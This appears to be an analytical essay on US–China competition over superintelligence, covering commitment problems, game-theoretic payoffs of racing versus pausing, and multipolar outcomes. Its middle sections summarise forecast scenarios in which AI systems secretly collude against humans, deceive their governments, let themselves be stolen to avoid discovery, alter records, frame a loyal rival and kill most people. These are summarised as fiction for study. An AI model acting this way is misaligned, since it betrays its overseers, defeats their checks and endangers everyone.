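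Commitment problems could become much worse. Germany's leaders in 1914 worried about how strong Russia would be in a few years. If a superintelligence can make years of discoveries in a month, the balance of power could shift every month, and each shift would give the side losing ground a reason to act immediately. The effect would be weaker if both systems advanced at the same pace. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of a decisive strategic advantage above 50 percent for a country that develops superintelligence alone, but that estimate doesn't apply to two countries that develop it at the same time.

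The rivals may bargain over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it feared he would use them to demand more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Computing power would be just as dangerous to hand over, because a country that gave up a tenth of its chips to settle one dispute would face the next with a weaker AI adviser.

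### Promises that machines could keep

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two ways to make promises believable. One is lie detection good enough to show whether leaders intend to honour the treaties they sign. This addresses only part of the problem, because Fearon's rising power may sincerely mean to be generous and then change its mind, or get a new government, once nobody can stop it. The other is to build the superintelligence so that it refuses to help its own country subjugate others. If this worked and outsiders could check it, it would remove the temptation to break the promise.

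*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story and published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in 2025, describes how two rival superintelligences could design a new one together to replace them both. They would build a compromise between their interests into it. Neither would need to trust the other's goodwill, because the machines that ran their economies and armies would enforce the compromise.

The replacement has to happen gradually, with each side checking the other. Suppose each side starts with 100 data centres and has converted 30 to the new system when one side tries to back out. That side still controls 70, but its 30 converted data centres enforce the treaty alongside its opponent's 100, so it is outnumbered 130 to 70. If only 10 had been converted, it would be outnumbered 110 to 90. The arrangement protects both sides well near the end but hardly at all at the start, and a country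 that had hidden 50 extra data centres could undermine it for a long time. It also requires people to know how to give a superintelligence a chosen set of goals, which *AI 2027* describes as impossible today.

A merger would be hard to undo. Human treaties have often lasted because governments could reinterpret or quietly ignore clauses that turned out badly. A system that enforced every clause would also enforce the bad ones, unless its designers gave both governments a way to amend it together.

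A side that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In the seabed example, America could publicly and irreversibly program its system to go to war unless America got 69 of the 100. China could then have 31 by giving in or 30 by fighting, so it would give in. But China could do the same first, and if both did it at once, they would have a war that neither wanted. Kokotajlo named this a commitment race in 2019. Each side has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully, because a side that learns the other has already committed can only give in or fight.

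As a defence, Yudkowsky has suggested giving in to unfair demands only some of the time. If China announced that it would accept 31 with a probability of 51 percent and otherwise fight, America's demand for 69 would bring it an average of 0.51 × 69 + 0.49 × 30, or about 49.9. That is slightly less than the 50 it could have had from an even split, so America would gain nothing by being greedy. Testing the defence would be terrible, since it would lead to war almost half the time. Two systems that disagreed in good faith about what was fair could also trigger the defence.

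### Whose side the systems are on

So far "America" and "China" have each meant a government and its AI acting together. Calling the two sides "opposed controllers" assumes that each system shares its controller's goals. If the systems instead pursue goals of their own, their interests could overlap even though their controllers' interests don't. Similarly, opposing divorce lawyers who charge by the hour can both profit from a long case.

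*AI 2027* contains the best-known example. In November 2027 the fictional Chinese laboratory is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American company's managers ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. This fits Fearon's theory, because a country that expects to reach a finish line soon and become much stronger has little reason to settle now.

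By early 2028 both countries have superhuman systems, called Agent-5 in America and DeepCent-2 in China, and both are secretly disloyal. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against people. Each then tells its country's leaders that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The generals on both sides hand over more of their forces to AI, and AI-managed factories spread across both countries.

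In 2029 the governments announce a peace treaty. A joint successor, Consensus-1, is to replace both systems. Its supposed goal is for America and China to flourish, but it actually combines the distorted goals of the two systems that designed it. It waits until mid-2030 and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The two systems do what Fearon thought rational governments ought to do. War between them would be costly, so they find a settlement that both prefer to fighting and make it binding by merging. The systems divide the world that people used to run, and people have no part in the settlement. The competition still ends with a singleton, although neither country has won and neither AI has beaten the other.

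The secret agreement of 2028 is the most important point in the story, but the main text gives it only one sentence. The story explains in detail how the later merger could be enforced, but not how two systems that distrust each other keep their agreement for the year before that. Perhaps each could threaten to expose the other, but a system that carried out the threat would invite questions about itself. The plot also requires both systems to be disloyal and to escape detection. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't treat the details as certain, because they think predicting such systems is like guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

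If only one system were disloyal, the loyal one could warn its controllers. The AI Futures Project explored something like this in 2026 in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*. In the scenario, an American system called Agent-4 expects its makers to discover that it is working against them, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. In China it joins forces with the leading Chinese system. To stop either from cheating, they combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into one organisation, and it no longer means much to call either system American or Chinese.

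Meanwhile, the American government orders Agent-4 and a more trustworthy system, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is disloyal. But Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts can't be sure which to believe. The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be disloyal, but by then the theft has happened. A treaty that relied on one superintelligence to inspect another could have the same problem.

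People do better in this story than in *AI 2027*. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, the final settlement allows Agent-4 up to 25 percent of the resources of space and the Chinese system up to 50 percent, and leaves the rest to people. A quarter of those resources would be an enormous amount, but people would keep it only as long as the system enforcing the settlement protected them.

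Both stories suggest that governments should make their agreements while people can still check them. Rodriguez and Cox describe a newer scenario by Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify that both are complying, and spend a decade working cautiously on safety. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040.

### One dominant AI or many

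A world of rival powers might not be a good place to live, even if their AI systems were loyal. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worries about what competition would do to people who have only their labour to sell, and he compares them to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and lorries did the same work for less than a horse cost to feed. People who own shares or land would do better, at least while their property rights lasted. Digital workers can copy themselves in minutes, so their numbers could grow until each earned barely enough to pay for its own electricity. Bostrom also thinks a multipolar outcome might not last, since one power could still pull ahead later.

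In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a danger that could arise without anyone intending harm. In his scenario, companies hand their management over to AI one after another, because those that do so outcompete those that don't. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, too fast for people to follow, and gradually use up things that people need, such as farmland and clean water. Shutting one company down achieves nothing, because a competitor takes over its business. Critch calls this arrangement a production web.

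Christiano objected that if each company's AI served its owners, it would warn them in time and help them act. He therefore thought the story depended on AI failing its owners after all. But a warning is not much use to owners who can't solve the problem alone. If America's generals know that automating their army is dangerous, but also that China is automating its own, an honest adviser might tell them to go ahead. The competition would then be at fault, rather than either government or either AI.

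Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about a world of many AIs. In 2026 he contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one system ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many systems of roughly equal power compete and cooperate. Under monotheism, people have to give the first superintelligence the right goals on the first try. They can learn from their failures under polytheism, because a flawed system soon has successors and its rivals can contain it, much as societies contain criminals. A company that fell a few months behind in such a world would lose customers but survive.

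Millidge thinks a single AI would become dominant only under unusual conditions, partly because of how strategy games such as *Civilization* play out. The strongest player could usually beat any other player one-on-one, but the others anticipate this and ally against it. This argument is weaker when there are only two superintelligences, because the weaker one has no equal to ally with. It could turn only to countries and companies with lesser AI, and their help might not make much difference.

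Millidge also notes that strong computer security makes it harder for a rogue AI to take over, but also harder for a trustworthy AI to remove a rogue rival, so the same precautions make a world of many AIs more likely. He doesn't claim that such a world would be safe. Systems that devote part of their effort to helping people could gradually lose ground to systems that devote everything to growth, as the comfortable country did in the earlier example. A balance of power on Earth might also break down when rivals begin to settle space, because whoever got there first and kept the others out could eventually control far more than the whole Earth.

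*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will try for sole dominance and a one-third chance that it will aim for a multipolar outcome. It estimates that an attempt at dominance would avoid catastrophe a quarter of the time, and an attempt at a multipolar outcome three quarters of the time. Multiplying these gives about a 17 percent chance of successful dominance by one nation, 25 percent for a successful multipolar outcome and 58 percent for catastrophe. These are one person's guesses and aren't based on a model. The large difference in safety comes mainly from the judgement that a project trying to dominate would cut corners.

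The essay counts an outcome as multipolar only if no nation gains a decisive strategic advantage before the end of the century. Even if the balance had only a 1 percent chance of breaking down each year, it would have slightly less than a 50 percent chance of surviving the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. For the balance to be likely to last, the annual risk would have to be well below 1 percent or fall over time, for instance because the two sides had agreed on a treaty that neither could break.

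## Whether a race to the line is worth running

Governments have to decide whether to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows if the race has a finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing if its main aim in AI is to reach superintelligence before anyone else. A racing country refuses to slow its own laboratories and tries to slow its rivals, though a government could do either without the other.

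### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they set out the case for it in four premises:

1. AGI, or something similarly powerful, is technically feasible soon.
2. A party that controls it while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another country is already racing or probably will.

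If all four premises are true, a country that holds back lets its rival decide its future. The premises are about self-interest, so they would justify China in racing as much as the United States. Anyone who thinks that only the United States should race needs a further premise, that an American victory would be better for the world.

Senior American officials accept this case. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, acknowledges that military AI may not do exactly what people want but considers moving too slowly the greater risk. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

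Some people who worry about safety also favour speed. They argue that researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful systems than weak ones, and that powerful systems could do part of the research. If so, slowing AI down would slow safety research too. If AI could cure diseases and make people richer, delay would also postpone those benefits.

Dario Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI partly because a lead would let them slow down. He made this argument in September 2026, when he called for a slower pace at the frontier. He had argued earlier that if AI companies in democracies all stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. His company, Anthropic, argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Racing involves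 both slowing the rival and refusing to slow down at home, and Amodei accepts only the first.

Epoch estimates that American models are seven months ahead of Chinese models on average. In principle, America could pause for three months and still be four months ahead. But the leading American companies are often only weeks apart, so a company that paused for three months on its own could lose its place to another American company long before China caught up. America can use its lead to pause only if its companies slow down together, so Amodei's plan needs them to coordinate.

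Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a similar argument in 2024. He thought America could "cash in" part of its lead during an intelligence explosion to work on safety, then negotiate with China from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that America would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, then either frighten Beijing into accepting its terms or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. Washington would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Amodei would slow down earlier, which makes a Chinese attack less likely, but his plan still depends on a government or an industry willing to give up part of its lead.

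### Dangerous if it is real, pointless if it is not

Scott Alexander complains in his Astral Codex Ten post that many people contradict themselves by dismissing the dangers of AI because it is just another technology, then rejecting any delay because America has to win. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country that falls behind can copy or steal what it lacks. Coming first would matter enormously in an overnight takeoff, but nobody would have time to correct the system at one level of capability before it reached the next. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in such a takeoff expects disaster.

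In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that if both are true, a race would be extremely dangerous.

One danger is war, because a rival that understood the stakes might attack the leader's project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would not need to race either. The leader might keep its project secret, but such large data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival might still expect to win, which would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety. The leader would also lose its advantage if the rival could steal its work, but preventing theft would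 give the rival more reason to attack.

The country might also lose control of its AI, which would be especially dangerous if the AI could defeat every army. To stay ahead of every rival, the AI would probably have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.

Finally, a race to protect American democracy from China could end up destroying that democracy, because the few people who controlled a superintelligence could overpower their own government as easily as a foreign one.

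If AI improves gradually instead, Katzke and Futerman expect rivals to keep up through their own projects and to have time to see a decisive lead coming and interfere. So racing is reckless if there is a finish line, and there is much less to win if there isn't one.

Even if racing is dangerous, it may still be a country's better option. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, America believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If America doesn't build it, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which America considers just as bad as losing control. Building is then the smaller risk, even though it endangers everyone. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If building also carried a 15 percent risk of a ruinous war, the total risk would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 23.5 percent, and holding back would be safer.

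Alexander also questions how much it matters who wins, as long as the AI does what its controller wants. He thinks a singularity would create more than enough wealth for everyone, and that any ruler who was not a sadist would let people enjoy it. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that nobody could revolt against a ruler with a superintelligence. This is not very reassuring, because such a ruler would also have no need to please his subjects.

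Being first can matter even without a finish line. Alexander concedes that AI might tip "a badly timed war". He overstates the effect of America's brief nuclear monopoly when he says it was enough to win the Second World War, because Germany had surrendered before the first test and Japan was already losing. Britain's code-breaking machines are a better example. They helped its convoys avoid German submarines at a critical time, even though they gave Britain no permanent advantage.

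The military value of a temporary lead depends on who chooses when to fight. If the chance of a war over Taiwan is 2 percent a year and a lead lasts six months, the chance of war during the lead is only about 1 percent. But if the side in the lead wanted a war, it could start one in those six months. Its rival would then have good reason to avoid falling far behind, though on the gap view it would not need to come first.

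A temporary lead can also turn into lasting dominance of a market. Microsoft's early success in operating systems for personal computers gave it decades of dominance, because customers wanted the system that ran the most programs and programmers wanted the one with the most customers. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few such network effects. Users can easily switch to a cheaper or faster model, and the companies keep changing places in the rankings. This could change if AI agents came to depend on years of stored customer information that no competitor could read.

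A lead can be valuable even if nobody wins. But if the race has no finish line, a government can weigh that value against the drawbacks, as it does with medicines or coal-fired power stations. It has no reason to accept a large risk of catastrophe for an advantage that may be gone in a year.

### The payoff tables

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with a game in which two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. They start with the payoffs an advocate of racing would assume, then change one number at a time. The table below shows one country's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones.

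| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. A race is more dangerous than advocates admit | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

At step 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, racing brings 4 instead of 3, and if the rival races, racing brings 2 instead of 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. The greater dangers at step 2 make this outcome worse but don't change either country's choice, because 1 is still better than 0.

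At step 3, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy". It is still weakly dominant, which means it is sometimes better than holding back and never worse. If the rival holds back, both choices bring 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race, so doubts about the finish line are not enough at this point to justify restraint.

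Step 4 does change the choice. If the rival holds back, holding back brings 5 and racing only 3. If the rival races, it is still better to race. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

5p > 3p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/3

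Katzke and Futerman's own table gives a country 10 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races, and 1 if both race. By the same calculation, restraint is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above 1/9. They conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect, because the more a country gains from mutual restraint, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back.

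These fractions are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. But their conclusion depends heavily on raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, and the countries get the extra 2 only if cooperation or deterrence works. If neither does, the payoffs return to those of step 3. If racing alone at step 3 were worth 2.9 instead of 3, the game would already be a trust dilemma, but a country would have to be at least 91 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

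Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a better argument, which does not require changing the payoffs. The tables treat each country's choice as having no effect on the other's, but they argue that racing makes a rival more likely to race by convincing it that it has to. Suppose the rival would hold back 80 percent of the time if America did, but only 20 percent of the time if America raced. Even with the payoffs at step 3, America would average 2.4 from restraint (0.8 × 3) and 1.4 from racing (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). This works only if the rival can see what America is doing and respond in time, a condition Fudenberg and Koh also found crucial. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens.

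### When a pause would be in a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster would have to be for selfish countries to pause. Dung is a co-author, so this is not independent support for his earlier paper. In the model, two countries each race or pause. There is a 15 percent chance that everyone loses control of the AI if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each country loses C if control is lost.

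W measures how much it matters who wins. It is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if the loser does just as well.

Suppose the countries are level, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1 in the model). If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, so its average payoff is

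0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This equals 0.5 when C is about 1.6. If losing control is worse than that, neither country gains by breaking a joint pause. But a country that pauses while its rival races has only an 18 percent chance of winning, so pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries may pause together or race together, depending on whether they trust each other.

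A pause becomes easier if winning matters less. With W at 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W is below about 0.39, a joint pause holds even when C is zero, because the winner would still lose its prize in a disaster. In this model, persuading governments that the winner would not take everything makes them more willing to pause.

The formulas also give some support to Amodei's idea of breathing room. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice. It would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused while its rival raced, so once C is above about 1.4, it does better to pause whatever its rival does. The follower prefers to race until C is above about 3.6. If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". A lead can therefore make a country more careful, but the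 world still isn't safe if the follower keeps racing.

In this model, even if both countries pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The model also has a built-in finish line, since the race stops as soon as one country succeeds. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might continue and build its own system, which would bring a further risk of losing control.

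They consider only two developers, and a pause would probably be harder with more. Rendall and colleagues mention the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party decides for everyone. If each of five developers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging. They point to open letters from scientists, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, new government safety institutes, and President Biden's order that developers share the results of safety tests. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Trump cancelled Biden's order soon after taking office. They also cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until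 it is demonstrably safe. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and two of the paper's co-authors are affiliated with it. Voters can also hold this view for years without making it a priority at elections.

### Whether China is racing

The case for racing also requires a rival that is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a race has begun. If one had, they would expect governments to invest heavily in the most advanced systems, researchers to stop moving freely between laboratories and countries, and companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models.

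The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on investment and concentration of resources supported the idea that it was racing to superintelligence. He concluded that people and organisations linked to the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that it was. Rendall and colleagues, who report this conclusion, also see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

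The best-known evidence on the other side is Alibaba's roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, which its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited it to argue that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. A company's roadmap is not government policy, but Beijing could take over a promising project later.

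Some of the evidence that China is not racing is weaker than it looks. A country that is behind has little to lose by publishing its models, and doing so makes it harder for the leader to charge high prices. China may also be spending less on the largest systems because American export controls have left it short of chips, so lower spending would not show that it has chosen restraint.

A secret programme is also possible. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. Even if they are right, a developer might still hide what a data centre is for, since one that serves millions of customers could also train a superintelligence.

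The evidence therefore supports the claim that China's government is not visibly racing to superintelligence, but it is a much weaker guide to what China would do if it thought America was about to win. Whether it justifies restraint depends on the payoffs. To justify restraint at step 4 of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument, a government needs to be only a little more than one-third sure that its rival will hold back, whereas at step 3 it would need to be certain.

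America's behaviour is also inconsistent with an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the fate of the world would be unlikely to help its main rival build one. Washington might, however, believe that such sales keep China dependent on American technology.

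### What to pursue instead

Jason Furman rejects the idea of a finish line, and so do Arbel and Tokson, who also think racing can help the rival. A new American model gives Chinese companies something to copy. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, which means training their own models on the responses. On this view, America could speed up without getting much further ahead.

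Arbel and Tokson still want America to lead. They would have the government support chip design, chip-making equipment, data centres and power generation, much as it supports other important industries. They would have American companies compete on reliability and safety as well as capability. A hospital choosing a system to check prescriptions might well prefer one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes to one that is better at mathematics.

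Without a finish line, a country may gain more from using AI widely than from building the best model. If the best model raises a firm's output by 20 percent but only a tenth of equally sized firms use it, total output rises by 2 percent. A model that raises output by 15 percent at half of those firms adds 7.5 percent. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a country might benefit from spreading AGI through its economy even if it did not lead in developing it. But widespread use can also spread the same flaw to hospitals, banks and power stations, which makes resilience more important.

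Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that resilience takes time that a race would not allow. Parliaments need time to debate laws, and institutions need time to adapt. Better AI can help, but it can't by itself settle a political dispute between America and China or stop companies from handing over too much authority to machines. Rendall and colleagues add that some of the work could favour defenders, though they say researchers still need to find out how.

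Countries could also share safety research without agreeing to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. But some safety techniques also make AI more useful, because an army is more willing to use a system that reliably follows orders, so governments may want to keep those techniques to themselves.

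A treaty would need a narrower target than AI in general. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would depend on a system that did not yet exist.

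That is doubtful if superintelligence develops out of ordinary commercial models, because companies would then train both in the same data centres. Better algorithms will also make large data centres less necessary. If the computing power needed to train a given system halves every year, a project that needs a million chips today will need only about a thousand in ten years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centres to remain easy to monitor for some time, but a treaty based on counting chips would have to become stricter every year.

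The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi in September 2026, Axios reported that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November. An incident channel is far less than an agreement to pause, but it could prevent a war if an AI escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack, and Washington could use the channel to explain that it had not.
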